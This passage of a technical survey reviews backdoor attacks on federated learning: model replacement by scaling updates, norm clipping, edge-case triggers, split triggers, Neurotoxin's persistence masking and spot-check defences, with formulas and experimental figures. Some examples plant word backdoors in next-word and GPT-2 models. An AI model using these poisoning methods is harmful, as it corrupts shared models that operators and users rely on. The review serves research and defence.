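Here $G^t$ is the shared model in round $t$ and $L_i$ is client $i$'s model after local training, so $L_i - G^t$ is that client's update. The server picks $m$ of the $n$ clients for the round and gives them equal weight. If the server's learning rate $\eta$ is $n/m$, the new shared model is the average of the picked clients' models. A smaller $\eta$ moves the shared model only part of the way to that average.

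Suppose there are 1,000 clients, $\eta$ is 10 and the server picks 100 clients per round. One parameter of the shared model is 0.50, and the attacker's local training moves it to 0.53, where the backdoor works. The server multiplies the attacker's update of 0.03 by one hundredth, so the shared value rises only to 0.5003.

Later rounds then erase what is left of the backdoor. In the two-class example with the bright corner pixel, honest images never used the parameter $b$, so training on them did not reverse the attacker's change. In a real network, the parameters that carry the backdoor also serve the ordinary task, so honest clients keep adjusting them. The server would have to select the attacker repeatedly, and the backdoor would still grow slowly.

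Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of this dilution in *Non-Cooperative Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*. They used 24-pixel patches as triggers on four image data sets, with ten clients in each round. When an attacker took part in one round and sent a poisoned update without enlarging it, the average success rate was between 0.07% and 2.7%, depending on the data set. When the attacker took part in every round for 200 rounds, still without enlarging the update, the average was between 86% and 99%. Dilution is therefore a much weaker defence in a federation of hospitals that all take part in every round.

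### Replacing the shared model

Bagdasaryan and colleagues' alternative is to work backwards from the result. Let $X$ be the model the attacker wants the server to end up with. Setting $G^{t+1} = X$ in the server's formula and solving for the attacker's submission $L_m$ gives

$$L_m = \frac{n}{\eta}\,(X - G^t) + G^t - \sum_{i=1}^{m-1}\big(L_i - G^t\big)$$

The last term is the sum of the honest updates, which the attacker cannot see. Close to convergence, however, the shared model already fits what the clients have in common. What remains in each update mostly reflects the peculiarities of one client's data, and these point in different directions and nearly cancel. Dropping the sum leaves

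$$L_m \approx \frac{n}{\eta}\,(X - G^t) + G^t$$

The attacker trains a backdoored model, subtracts the shared model from it and multiplies the difference by $n/\eta$. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this model replacement.

In the example, $n/\eta$ is 100, so the attacker submits 100 × 0.03 + 0.50 = 3.50. The server receives an update of 3.00, multiplies it by one hundredth and moves the shared value to 0.53. If the other 99 updates add up to −0.4 instead of zero, the result is 0.526, which is probably close enough. Early in training the approximation is much worse. If each honest client still moves the parameter up by 0.05, their updates add up to 4.95 and the shared value rises to about 0.58.

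With plain averaging, $n/\eta$ equals the number of clients in the round. An attacker who does not know this number can raise the factor a little each time the server picks one of its clients, then check whether the next shared model contains the backdoor. The factor need not be exact. In a test where the exact value was 100, smaller factors still gave high backdoor accuracy, and larger ones did not break the model's ordinary accuracy.

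The attacker starts from the current shared model and trains $X$ on a mixture of correct and backdoored examples, so that $X$ learns both the main task and the backdoor. A low learning rate keeps $X$ close to the shared model, which makes the submitted update smaller and helps the backdoor survive later rounds.

### Backdoors that need no change to the input

Bagdasaryan and colleagues concentrated on semantic backdoors, which are triggered by features already present in some inputs, such as green paint on a car. Ordinary users can therefore trigger such a backdoor without knowing it. An attacker who wants to control when the backdoor is triggered can choose a feature that nobody else has, such as an unusual hat.

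In a keyboard that suggests the next word, the trigger can be the start of a sentence that the victim types, and the attacker chooses the word suggested to complete it. One of the ten backdoors that Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested suggests "delicious" after "pasta from Astoria is", and another suggests "Bing" after "search online using". Repeated suggestions could influence what people think of a company or a person, which is a different kind of harm from a misread stop sign.

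Bagdasaryan and colleagues compare this with an evasion attack, using the example of a car that recognises road signs. An evasion attacker who wanted cars to read a certain advertisement as a stop sign would have to visibly alter hundreds of billboards. A semantic backdoor in the shared model would make every car that uses the model misread the unaltered advertisement.

They also argue that backdoors with an artificial pixel pattern are strictly weaker than evasion attacks, because the attacker has to interfere with both the training and the input. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) give a reason to doubt this in their survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*. The same planted trigger works on any input and on any model that learned from the poisoned examples, while evasion attacks that have to work across many inputs and models are less effective. A backdoor may be useful to an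 attacker who can't compute a new alteration for each input, such as one who only has a sticker.

### What one client achieved

Bagdasaryan and colleagues ran two simulations. In the first, 100 clients trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with ten clients taking part in each round and an uneven mixture of classes on each client. The attacker wanted the model to classify certain cars as birds. The three triggers were green paint (30 photographs in the data set), racing stripes (21) and a vertically striped wall behind the car (12). For each trigger, the attacker held all but three of the photographs, and those three served as the test.

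The second simulation used Reddit posts to train a model that predicts the next word. Each of 83,293 users was a client, with an average of 247 posts, and the server picked 100 clients per round. The attacker replaced the end of its training sequences with the trigger sentence and trained only on the final word. The scaling factor was 100 in both simulations.

After a single round with one dishonest client, the model's accuracy on the backdoor task rose to almost 100% in both simulations, and its ordinary accuracy did not change noticeably. Poisoned data without scaling did not introduce the backdoor at all. One client could also plant all ten word backdoors in one submission, each with at least 90% accuracy, while lowering accuracy on ordinary text by less than one percentage point.

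They then let the attacker control a fixed share of clients, had the server select clients at random, and averaged the backdoor accuracy over 100 rounds.

| Task | Model replacement | Data poisoning with similar success |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 100 clients | 1% (one client) | 20% (20 clients) |
| Reddit, about 80,000 clients, 50% average backdoor accuracy | 0.01% (eight clients) | 400 clients, or 2.5% (about 2,000) |

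The last cell has two figures because the paper is inconsistent. Its introduction gives 400 clients, while its results section gives 2.5%. Model replacement needs far fewer clients by either figure, 50 times fewer by the first and about 250 times fewer by the second.

The 50% is an average, and the result of any one run depends on how often the server happens to pick the attacker's clients. If eight of 80,000 clients are malicious and the server picks 100 per round, it would pick a malicious one about once in 100 rounds on average, and in more than a third of 100-round runs it would pick none. The same eight clients could therefore have no effect in one run and control the model's answer to the trigger sentence in another.

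The backdoor accuracy for images comes from 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of just three photographs, so it shows little about green cars in general. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also made sure that no honest client had a photograph with the trigger. They say the attack still works when honest clients hold similar images, but that the model then loses the backdoor sooner.

The central result has held up, however. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the single-round attack with their patches and a scaling factor of 100, and its average success rate was between 98.9% and 99.8% on all four data sets. They also found that replacement can do damage any operator would notice. When eight attackers replaced the model in turn, ten rounds apart, ordinary accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, ended at 0.5%, no better than guessing.

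### One photograph instead of a trigger

Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018) independently developed a similar attack in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*. Their attacker also controls one client and enlarges its update, but in the main experiment aims only to make the shared model classify one particular Fashion-MNIST photograph of a sandal as a sneaker. This is targeted poisoning, because the attack has no trigger that would work on other photographs.

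Model replacement multiplies the whole difference between the attacker's model and the shared one, whereas Bhagoji and colleagues' refined attack multiplies only the part of the update that teaches the false label, leaving the part from ordinary training at its normal size. With ten clients all taking part in every round, their basic attack made the shared model highly confident in the wrong answer after three rounds, while the model still reached good general accuracy. A version of the attack also worked when the server used Krum or the median instead of averaging.

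They also tested data poisoning, in which the malicious client added 1,000 copies of the sandal, labelled as a sneaker, to its training data and sent the resulting update without enlarging it. The shared model's answer did not change. This seems to conflict with Nguyen and colleagues' finding that an attacker who takes part in every round can succeed without enlarging its updates. The results probably differ because honest clients hold thousands of correctly labelled sandals, which contradict the false label, but no images with the patch used in Nguyen and colleagues' attack.

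Bhagoji and colleagues wrote that model replacement is ineffective before the model has converged. The derivation supports them in part, because the honest updates do not cancel out early in training. Bagdasaryan and colleagues replied that their attack works in any round, though they agreed that it works better late and that the model soon forgets backdoors planted in the first rounds. They also objected that Bhagoji and colleagues' attack enlarges the learning rate on the false examples, which makes the model forget them quickly, so the attacker has to take part in every round. That would be a serious obstacle among phones, though only a minor one among ten hospitals.

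### Why federated learning is exposed

Researchers still disagree about how much model replacement matters outside simulations. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) calls it highly effective but less realistic in practical systems, while *CARVY-FL* (2026) treats a backdoor combined with model replacement as the main threat to defend against.

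Nobody inspects the clients' training data in federated learning, so, as Goldblum and colleagues point out, an attacker does not need correct labels and can use even the crudest mislabelled images. However, an attacker who only feeds bad data to the normal training program contributes a small share of the averaged update, which dilutes the backdoor. This method needed hundreds or thousands of clients, while model replacement needed eight.

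A client can escape dilution because it also controls its own training. It can change the learning rate, train for longer or multiply the result by 100, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues note that existing frameworks did not check whether a client had trained correctly. Some systems do have such checks. In *Towards Federated Learning at Scale*, Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues (2019) say that Google's production system uses an Android security feature to verify that a genuine device and a genuine app are taking part, which gives "some protection" against compromised phones.

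The size of the scaled update also helps the defender. The attacker in the example sends 3.00 to obtain a change of 0.03. In a round with 6,500 phones, a size Google has used for Gboard, the attacker would have to scale the update by a factor of 6,500 under plain averaging. A server can limit the size of every update it accepts (norm clipping), although researchers have disagreed since 2019 about whether that is enough.

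Secure aggregation hides the oversized update, but not the total for the round. Suppose honest updates to the parameter in the example are independent and typically about 0.05 in either direction. Then 99 of them will add up to about 0.5 in either direction, and an extra 3.00 will stand out. The total would reveal that something was wrong with the round, but not which client was responsible. In Google's 2019 system, cryptographic overhead limited each group to a few hundred phones, so the server added up several groups and could have compared their subtotals. This comparison helps less if the attacker uses a smaller factor or divides the update among several clients.

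When data is spread unevenly across clients, honest clients can submit models that look abnormal. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested this on their CIFAR-10 federation after the shared model had reached 91% accuracy. Over the next 100 rounds, 28 of the 100 clients submitted a model with 10% accuracy, the level of random guessing, at least once. A server that rejected such models would lose much of its honest training data. Replacing the average with the median also lowered the word model's accuracy from 19.3% to 16.2%, even without an attack. Both groups also showed that an attacker who knows how the server screens updates can shape a malicious update to pass.

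But variety among clients helps the defender too. In a large federation, some client probably has correctly labeled photographs of green cars, and its updates work against the backdoor. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that backdoors with common triggers faded sooner. An attacker therefore has a reason to choose a rare trigger, which fewer people will encounter.

Anyone with a phone can enrol in a federation of phones, and Google's system lets phones take part anonymously, so it cannot exclude people by identity. Bonawitz and colleagues mention that device checks also do not address a "content farm" that uses many genuine, unmodified phones to steer the model. Random selection helps the defender, because an attacker cannot decide when the server will pick its phone. *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) lists this and uncertainty about the server's aggregation rule as reasons why backdoors are harder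 to plant in federated learning than in a central data set.

Selection is not perfectly random in practice. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a Japanese keyboard model that Google trained for 3,000 rounds over 38 days. Of the 35.5 million phones available at some point, 8.5 million (24%) contributed. The server was more likely to pick phones that were available often or at unpopular times. An attacker could presumably improve the odds that its phones are picked by leaving them plugged in and on wi-fi all day.

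Finally, training continues in rounds, and each time the server picks one of the attacker's clients, the attacker can check whether training is close to convergence and whether an earlier backdoor still works, then try again. Bagdasaryan and colleagues count an attack as successful if the model shows high backdoor accuracy for even one round, because some people may be using the model at that moment.

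This standard is too generous to the attacker for a system like Google's. According to Bonawitz and colleagues, the models do not make predictions for users during training. Before releasing a finished model, Google compares it with alternatives in live tests. These tests would probably not reveal a backdoor, because they measure ordinary use, but the backdoor has to last until the end of training to reach users. Each later round without an attacker tends to weaken it. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, the success rate of a single-round attack fell towards zero within 100 rounds on three data sets, although on CIFAR-10 it dropped and then climbed back to nearly 70%.

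Google has since changed its system in a way that prevents model replacement. The 2026 paper by Daly and colleagues describes keyboard models for which phones no longer compute updates. Each phone encrypts its training data and uploads it once, and training runs on Google's servers inside protected hardware that decrypts the data only for programs published in advance. Google still calls this federated learning, under a broader definition it adopted in 2024. Because clients send no updates, an attacker cannot multiply one by 100. An attacker can still upload false examples, which the server's operator cannot read, but an unmodified program processes them alongside millions of other uploads (17.8 million for the Japanese model). The largest models Google had trained this way had 10 million parameters.

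## Whether planted backdoors last, from 2019

Model replacement requires the attacker to send an update many times larger than an honest one, and the backdoor usually fades once the attacker stops taking part. A server could therefore defend itself by limiting the size of updates and training for longer. Since 2019 researchers have disagreed about how well these defences work.

### Limiting the size of an update

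Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, tested norm clipping, in which the server scales down every update that is too long:

$$\tilde u_k = \frac{u_k}{\max\left(1,\ \lVert u_k\rVert_2 / M\right)}$$

Here $\lVert u_k\rVert_2$ is the length of client $k$'s update (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and $M$ is the limit. Updates longer than $M$ are scaled down to length $M$ without changing their direction, and shorter ones are left unchanged.

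Suppose 30 clients with equal amounts of data take part in a round, and the server limits each update to a length of 3. An attacker who wants to move the shared model by a distance of 1 has to send an update of length 30. The server shrinks it to 3, so the model moves by only 0.1. The attacker could try again in later rounds, but honest clients would pull the model back in the meantime.

Sun and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the limit, $M$. Their attacker trains a backdoored model that stays within $M/30$ of the shared model, then multiplies the difference by 30, so the update stays within the limit.

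Sun and colleagues ran the attack on EMNIST, using handwritten digits from 3,383 people with about 100 images each, and the server picked 30 people per round. The attacker wanted the model to read certain people's 7s as 1s, usually about 300 images from 30 people. Unlike Bagdasaryan and colleagues, Sun and colleagues let honest clients hold some of these images with the correct labels.

One dishonest client took part in every round, which is the average to expect if 3.3% of all users are dishonest. In most rounds, about 90% of honest updates had a norm below 2. Limiting each update's norm to 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of accuracy. A limit of 5 did not stop it, but adding a little random noise to every parameter helped. Even without a defence, the attack was weaker when fewer than 1% of users were dishonest. Sun and colleagues concluded that an attacker needs many clients to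 have reasonable success.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues had found clipping with noise less effective. In their test the backdoor survived if the attacker controlled at least 5% of the participants in a single round (50 of 1,000), and the settings that stopped it greatly reduced the model's ordinary accuracy. The difference is probably due partly to the task, because clipping works best when honest updates are short and similar in length. The server can then set a limit that barely affects them.

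*Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) repeated the EMNIST experiment and added two language tasks. Without a defence, the backdoor worked on about 88% of the attacker's digits after 300 rounds. A limit of 5 plus noise reduced this to 16%. On Reddit posts, a limit of 10 left the three backdoors working 60% to 70% of the time. For a model that classifies tweets as positive or negative, a limit of 15 left the backdoor at about 43%, and noise lowered it only to 35%. The limits differ between tasks, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the defence seems to work much better on digits than on text.

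Adding noise is a technique from differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that a trained model reveals little about any one participant. Sun and colleagues add far less noise than such a guarantee normally needs. In the 2020 replication, accuracy on the digits fell to 62% when the clients themselves added enough noise for a reasonable guarantee, compared with about 90% with clipping alone.

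Under secure aggregation, the server cannot see individual updates, so it cannot measure their length. Sun and colleagues pointed to cryptographic proofs that an update is within the limit, but in 2019 nobody had an efficient way to run them at this scale. Sun and colleagues also left open whether an attacker who expects to take part in many rounds could plan a better attack within the limit.

### Inputs that honest clients rarely hold

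Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, replied with such an attack, using inputs that few or no honest clients have. In Sun's test, honest clients had kept correcting the attacker because they held 7s of the same kind. Wang and colleagues define an "edge-case" set as labelled examples whose inputs each have probability at most $p$, for some small $p$ above zero. They exclude inputs that never occur because these are easier to detect.

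| Task | Clients | Rare inputs | Attacker's label or word |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 200 | Southwest Airlines planes | "truck" |
| EMNIST digits | 3,383 | 7s from old Swedish church records | "1" |
| ImageNet photographs | 1,000 | People in traditional Cretan costume | An unrelated class |
| Sentiment of tweets | 1,948 | Praise for the film director Yorgos Lanthimos | "negative" |
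| Next word on Reddit | 80,000 | Sentences about Athens | A word that makes the sentence hostile |

The experiments tested three versions of the attack. In the first, the dishonest client only changes its data and runs the normal training program. In the second, it also keeps its model within a set distance of the shared one, so the update is small enough to pass a size limit. The third adds model replacement, in which the client trains within a much smaller distance and then scales up its update until it just fits the limit.

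One dishonest client took part in every tenth round. The defences were clipping, noise, Krum, Multi-Krum and the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. With a carefully chosen distance, the second and third versions got past all of them. Krum even helped the attacker, because a poisoned update that looked typical became the entire new model without being enlarged.

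The version of the attack that only changes data was less effective. It got past clipping and the geometric median, apparently by adding a little of the backdoor with each update, but not past Krum. Multi-Krum stopped it on photographs but not on tweets. A client with too few rare examples barely planted the backdoor, while one with only rare examples produced an update that stood out more.

On the digits, Wang and colleagues set the clipping limit at 2, stricter than the 3 that had been enough for Sun and colleagues, and their attacker took part a tenth as often. The comparison is imperfect because the networks and starting points differed, but it suggests that clipping had worked partly because honest clients were undoing the attack between rounds. When honest clients held half of the rare examples with correct labels, the backdoor was weaker but still fairly strong, and when they held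 90% it was weaker again.

The harm is also narrower than in earlier attacks, since few users will ever send the model a photograph of a Southwest plane. Wang and colleagues answer that such errors affect small groups, such as people with unusual handwriting or people wearing a particular ethnic dress, and that ordinary testing is unlikely to include them.

Defences can hurt the same groups. In one test, ten honest clients held correctly labelled photographs of Southwest planes. Krum never selected an update from any of them, and Multi-Krum did so only when several of them were in the same round. In another test, one of 90 honest clients had 588 extra photographs of WOW Airlines planes, all correctly labelled. Krum rejected updates from both the attacker and this client, and the final model was poor at recognising those planes. Adding noise reduced accuracy on Southwest planes more than on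 planes in general.

### Backdoors, adversarial examples and detection

Wang and colleagues also argue from theory that backdoors are hard to rule out. Their main theorem is that if a small change to an input can fool a network, then a small change to its weights can plant a backdoor.

Take one layer with weights $W$, and let $h_j$ be what this layer receives when the network processes example $j$. Suppose that a small change to each rare input would fool the network, and that this change shifts what the layer receives by $e_j$. The attacker looks for a change $\Delta$ to the weights such that

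$$\Delta h_j = 0 \ \text{ for ordinary examples}, \qquad \Delta h_j = W e_j \ \text{ for rare examples}$$

The first condition keeps the layer's output for ordinary examples unchanged. The second makes the new layer's output for an unaltered rare input match the old layer's output for the altered version, so the rest of the network makes the same mistake.

For example, let $W = (1, -1)$ and let a positive score mean "truck". An ordinary truck gives $h = (1, 0)$ and scores 1. A rare plane gives $(0.6, 0.8)$ and scores −0.2. Shifting the plane by $(0.2, -0.2)$ would raise its score to 0.2. Adding $\Delta = (0, 0.5)$ to the weights gives the same score without changing the plane, and the truck still scores 1. If the plane's second value were 0.08, $\Delta$ would have to be ten times larger to raise the score by the same 0.4. Rare inputs suit the attacker partly because they tend to lie further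 from ordinary ones, so a smaller weight change is enough.

The theorem bounds the size of the change:

$$\lVert \Delta \rVert \le \frac{\varepsilon\,\sqrt{r}}{\rho}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the limit on the change to each input, $r$ is the number of rare examples, and $\rho$ is close to zero if some example's representation is almost a mixture of the others.

The theorem relies on strong assumptions. The network has to be fully connected, and in at least one layer the representations of all the examples, ordinary and rare, must be linearly independent. That layer therefore needs at least as many inputs as there are examples, or 50,000 for the CIFAR-10 training set. The theorem also guarantees only that the listed ordinary examples keep their answers, so accuracy on new inputs could still change. It proves that suitable weights exist, but the experiments are better evidence that an attacker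 can steer a shared model to them despite averaging and a size limit.

Deciding whether a network ever disagrees with a given correct labelling function is NP-hard, so no known method of finding such disagreements is fast in every case. This result counts any disagreement as a backdoor, including ordinary mistakes. The hard cases need not be typical, and Neural Cleanse does find some planted triggers.

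The second result constructs two functions that differ only on a tiny part of the possible inputs. Suppose one always outputs zero, and the other outputs zero unless the average pixel of an image is above 0.75. For 784 independent random pixels, the chance of such an image is below $e^{-98}$. Everywhere else the two functions agree and their gradients are zero, so the gradients can't guide a search toward the inputs where they differ. (The paper's proof sketch uses a threshold of 0.5, which about half of all random images would exceed, but the argument works with a higher one.) Real images are not random pixels, and a real network's gradients need not be zero around its backdoor.

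### Splitting the trigger among several clients

*DBA* ("distributed backdoor attack"; Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2020) divided the trigger among several clients controlled by one attacker. In the image experiments, the trigger was four short white bars near a corner. Each of four dishonest clients stamped one bar on its training images, so no client trained on the complete trigger. The researchers tested the backdoor with all four bars together.

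In one MNIST test, the four clients sent enlarged updates in rounds 12, 14, 16 and 18, while a single client with the complete trigger sent one enlarged update in round 18. Fifty rounds later, the divided backdoor still worked 89% of the time and the single client's worked 21% of the time. Xie and colleagues also tested FoolsGold, a defence that gives less weight to clients whose updates resemble one another. On MNIST, the divided attack reached a success rate of 91.55% by round 30, compared with 2.91% for the single client. They concluded that splitting a backdoor makes it stronger, longer-lasting and harder to detect, and many later papers adopted the idea.

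The comparison changed two things at once. Xie and colleagues matched the total number of trigger pixels, but they compared four dishonest clients with one. The four sent four times as many poisoned updates, which alone may be enough to plant a stronger backdoor.

Results in their appendix suggested this. When the single client also attacked four times, with a quarter as many poisoned examples in each batch, the split attack did better on MNIST and a set of loan records but worse on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. Xie and colleagues did not consider this comparison entirely fair, since the single client attacked four times while the others attacked once each. In a second version, which gave each of the single client's updates a quarter of its data, the split backdoor still lasted longer.

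Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, a review with new experiments from November 2026, looked for the missing comparison. None of the 19 studies of distributed backdoors they coded had tested a split trigger against the same number of attackers using the complete one. They therefore ran three versions side by side:

- one dishonest client with the complete trigger
- four dishonest clients, each with the complete trigger
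- four dishonest clients, each with one piece

Comparing the first two versions shows the effect of adding attackers, and comparing the last two shows the effect of splitting. All versions used the same 100 clients, the same uneven data and the same random selection of ten clients per round. The attackers could take part for 200 rounds, followed by 100 rounds with only honest clients. Each setting had five runs. Of the 875 planned runs, 20 in the main experiment did not complete.

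Adding attackers raised the attack success rate in every repetition of every setting, with average gains ranging from 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points. The largest gain came from a test with fourteen attackers, while the main experiment, which used four, gave gains of up to 64.6 points. When the split and unsplit versions had the same chance to tune their training, splitting changed the success rate by between −16.5 and +18.5 points.

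Lian and colleagues first set the length of the attackers' local training to suit the complete trigger. On small image networks, the split trigger then did up to 56.1 points worse than the complete one, because the networks often failed to learn it at all. With longer local training, most of the gap disappeared and the split trigger did slightly better.

They also repeated the staggered attack with enlarged updates on CIFAR-10. After 100 honest rounds, the split trigger kept 8.5 points more attack success than the single attacker, much as Xie and colleagues had reported, but four clients with the complete trigger kept 22.8 points more. One client that attacked four times came within 6.1 points of those four, so the split trigger's original advantage came from attacking four times.

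### Where the pieces sit

Splitting the trigger helped when its pieces were far apart. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, after 100 honest rounds, the split trigger's success rate was 9.6 points below the complete trigger's when the bars sat close together, as in Xie's layout. It was 3.8 points above with the bars 8 pixels apart, and 16.6 points above with one bar in each corner of the image. Moving the bars hardly changed the complete trigger's success, so the gain came from how the clients had trained.

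This contradicts Xie and colleagues, who found the four-corner layout weak and suspected that the network could not connect pieces so far apart. Their attackers sent a few enlarged updates, while those in Lian and colleagues' corner tests sent many of normal size. With short local training, the small networks also did worse with the corner layout, by about 63 points, and Lian and colleagues did not retest them with longer training. They do not know whether the distance between the pieces or their position in the corners is responsible.

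A network trained on separate pieces of a trigger does not need to connect them. In models trained this way, the most effective single piece had a median of 86% of the full trigger's success rate, and in 19 of 60 models one piece alone worked at least 80% of the time. In models trained on the complete trigger, the median was 19%. So the four clients had planted several triggers that each partly work. Lian and colleagues also looked at 15 papers that use Xie's attack to test a defence or as a comparison, and none of those papers checked whether single pieces still worked.

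In their own tests, a defence that removed the full trigger left no part of it working. But after a repair with Neural Cleanse, which also lowered ordinary accuracy by 5.6 to 9.6 points, the corner version still succeeded 58.4% of the time, compared with 35.4% for the complete trigger.

Splitting the trigger did not help updates get past robust aggregation. Multi-Krum kept the success rate below 3% for every version of the attack on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10 the rate was 3.0% for the split trigger and 9.4% for the complete one. Clipping with noise held every version below 1% on MNIST, but when four attackers used the complete trigger, the success rate was 66% on Fashion-MNIST and 71.5% on CIFAR-10. Those attackers made up 4% of clients, slightly more than the 3.3% in Sun's test. As in the 2020 replication, a defence that looked good on handwritten digits did much worse on harder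 tasks.

All these results are for small patches on images. The smaller effects are uncertain because each setting had only five repetitions. Lian and colleagues treat the corner tests as exploratory because they designed them after seeing the main results.

### Why backdoors fade

A backdoor fades after the attacker's last update because honest clients keep adjusting the parameters that hold it. Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Neurotoxin*, proposed putting the backdoor in parameters that honest clients rarely change.

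Suppose the backdoor works as long as one parameter stays above 0.52, and the attacker has raised it to 0.53. If honest updates move this parameter by about 0.02 in either direction each round, the backdoor may be gone after one round. If they move it by only 0.0002, random drift would typically take about 2,500 rounds to bring it down to 0.52, and even if every update lowered it, that would take 50 rounds.

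This is possible because honest updates are lopsided: a small share of the parameters accounts for most of an update's length. The attacker can find them without seeing anybody else's data:

1. Take the latest change in the shared model, which every client can work out, as a forecast of the next honest update.
2. Mark the parameters that changed most, for example the top 1%.
3. Train on the poisoned examples, but cancel every change to the marked parameters.
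4. Send the result as usual.

The third step is the only addition to an ordinary backdoor attack, and Zhang and colleagues describe it as a single line of code.

The researchers measured persistence as a backdoor's "lifespan", the number of rounds after the attacker's last update during which its accuracy stays above 50%. Most of their tests trained a next-word model on Reddit posts, with 8,000 clients and ten taking part in each round. The attacker wanted the model to complete a phrase about people of some nationality or skin colour with an insult. The server clipped all updates to the tightest limit that did not slow honest training.

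| Reddit test | Rounds attacked | Lifespan, ordinary attack | Lifespan, Neurotoxin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-word trigger | 80 | 78 | 123 |
| Two-word trigger | 80 | 54 | 93 |
| One-word trigger | 80 | 32 | 122 |
| 100 clients per round | 150 | 56 | 154 |
| No noise | 40 | 17 | 70 |
| Server adds noise | 40 | 13 | 41 |

In the most striking example, the ordinary backdoor's success rate fell below 50% after 11 rounds and Neurotoxin's after 67. Across ten tasks, Neurotoxin mostly made backdoors last two to five times as long. The gain was largest when the trigger was a common word, because honest clients also train on common words and so quickly overwrite an ordinary backdoor. One-word triggers are also the most dangerous, since a user can set one off by typing a single everyday word.

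Adding noise shortened Neurotoxin's lifespan by about 40%, a larger effect than it had on the ordinary attack. Honest updates already disturb the parameters that an ordinary backdoor uses, so a little added noise makes less difference to it. A defence that applies only the largest entries of the combined update should, in theory, block Neurotoxin completely, because the attack avoids those entries. In tests on Reddit data, this defence weakened the attack but did not stop it.

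The clipping limit did not prevent any of these backdoors, although the attacker controlled few clients. In the test with 100 clients per round, the attacker sent 150 of the 300,000 updates, or one in 2,000. This counts against Sun's conclusion that success takes many dishonest clients. However, the attacker was guaranteed a place in 150 rounds, and a lifespan of 154 rounds is short in a federation of phones, where training can take thousands of rounds. If the attacker's last turn came in the middle of such a run, the backdoor would probably be gone by the end. A dishonest hospital in a small federation can avoid this by taking part until the final round.

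Later studies report that backdoors last longer, but their results are hard to compare. Lian and colleagues found that 12 of the 19 studies they examined never measured whether the backdoor persisted after the attackers left. Success during the attack mainly reflects how many poisoned updates are still arriving. In one of the other studies, an attack that gave 14 clients different combinations of trigger pieces kept a success rate of 99.5% on MNIST, 79.5% on CIFAR-10 and 57.8% on traffic signs after 120 honest rounds. In a comparison by Lian and colleagues, a similar scheme gained only 0.2 to 9.1 points over 14 clients that all used the complete trigger.

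They also ran their own version of Neurotoxin, which did worse than a plain single attacker, though they caution that the tuned original may do better. Still, the size of Neurotoxin's advantage seems to depend on the setting, and none of the 19 studies had compared its own attack with Neurotoxin on the same schedule.

### Models trained by many parties in turn

Most of these experiments used image classifiers or small word models. Zhang and colleagues included GPT-2, a language model whose 120 million parameters make it very small by current standards. Larger models can also be trained by federated instruction tuning, in which each client uses its own example requests and answers to teach a shared language model to follow requests. Lian and colleagues list this as one of the settings where the effect of splitting a trigger is still an open question.

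Hu and colleagues' results, which cover a single developer, suggest that how long a backdoor lasts in a language model depends on how the attacker writes the poison. Backdoors planted with prose documents outlasted those planted with imitation transcripts. Instruction tuning uses data more like the transcripts, but it comes late, so less clean training follows it.

In *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training*, Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2026) asked whether the fading of backdoors can itself serve as a defence. In their setting, the owner of a model cannot afford to train it and hands out the work one step at a time to outside trainers. Unlike in ordinary federated learning, the trainers all see the same data and their updates are not averaged, so a dishonest trainer controls the whole of any step it is given.

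They describe training as a contest between two numbers. The attacker needs $\tau$ malicious steps to plant the backdoor. Once planted, it survives up to $\pi$ honest steps in a row, and one more removes it. Any malicious step in between restores it to full strength. If each step goes to an honest trainer with probability $q$ and a dishonest one with probability $p = 1-q$, the expected number of steps until the backdoor disappears is

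$$\frac{1-q^{\pi+1}}{p\,q^{\pi+1}}$$

Seddik and colleagues measured $\tau = 2$ and $\pi = 27$ for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a small patch as the trigger. The formula gives about 33 steps when 1% of trainers are dishonest and about 180 when 10% are. When half are dishonest, it gives about 537 million, because 28 honest steps in a row almost never happen.

How soon the attacker can plant the backdoor again depends on whether one honest step wipes out a half-finished attempt. Seddik and colleagues compute both extremes for $\tau = 5$, $\pi = 10$ and 10% dishonest trainers. The backdoor is active 0.02% of the time if an honest step wipes out the attempt and 68.6% of the time if it doesn't. The theory alone is therefore not very informative about moderate numbers of attackers.

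Their defence adds spot checks. The owner audits 10% of the steps at random with a method assumed to catch 90% of malicious updates. It throws out any update it catches and reduces that trainer's chance of future work by cutting its weight by a fifth. They simulated 100 trainers, half of them dishonest, over 10,000 steps:

| Training | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single trainer, no defence | 99.80% | 79.65% |
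| Many trainers, fading only | 99.52% | 80.09% |
| Many trainers, fading and 10% audits | 7.20% | 80.06% |

The spot checks added about 3% to the running time. Fading alone did not help here, so the spot checks are essential with this many dishonest trainers.

It is not clear why they worked so well. If the penalty applies to each trainer separately, dishonest trainers would still take about a quarter of the steps at the end of the run, by a rough calculation from these settings. That should be often enough to keep restoring a backdoor that survives 27 honest steps. The reported drop would make more sense if one detection reduced the weight of all the dishonest trainers, but an owner could do that only by knowing who they are.

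The defence also depends on the attacker not knowing when training will end. An attacker who knew could wait and poison the last few steps, leaving no honest training afterwards to remove the backdoor. Seddik and colleagues suggest that the defence could extend to large language models trained across many sites, but they tested it only on the image classifier.

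## Small changes to every training example, from 2021

Adding a few harmful examples to a training set has rarely lowered a neural network's accuracy by more than about 15 points. In 2021 two groups reduced accuracy far more with unlearnable examples, which are made by changing every training image too slightly to see. A network trained on these images fits them almost perfectly but fails on ordinary ones.

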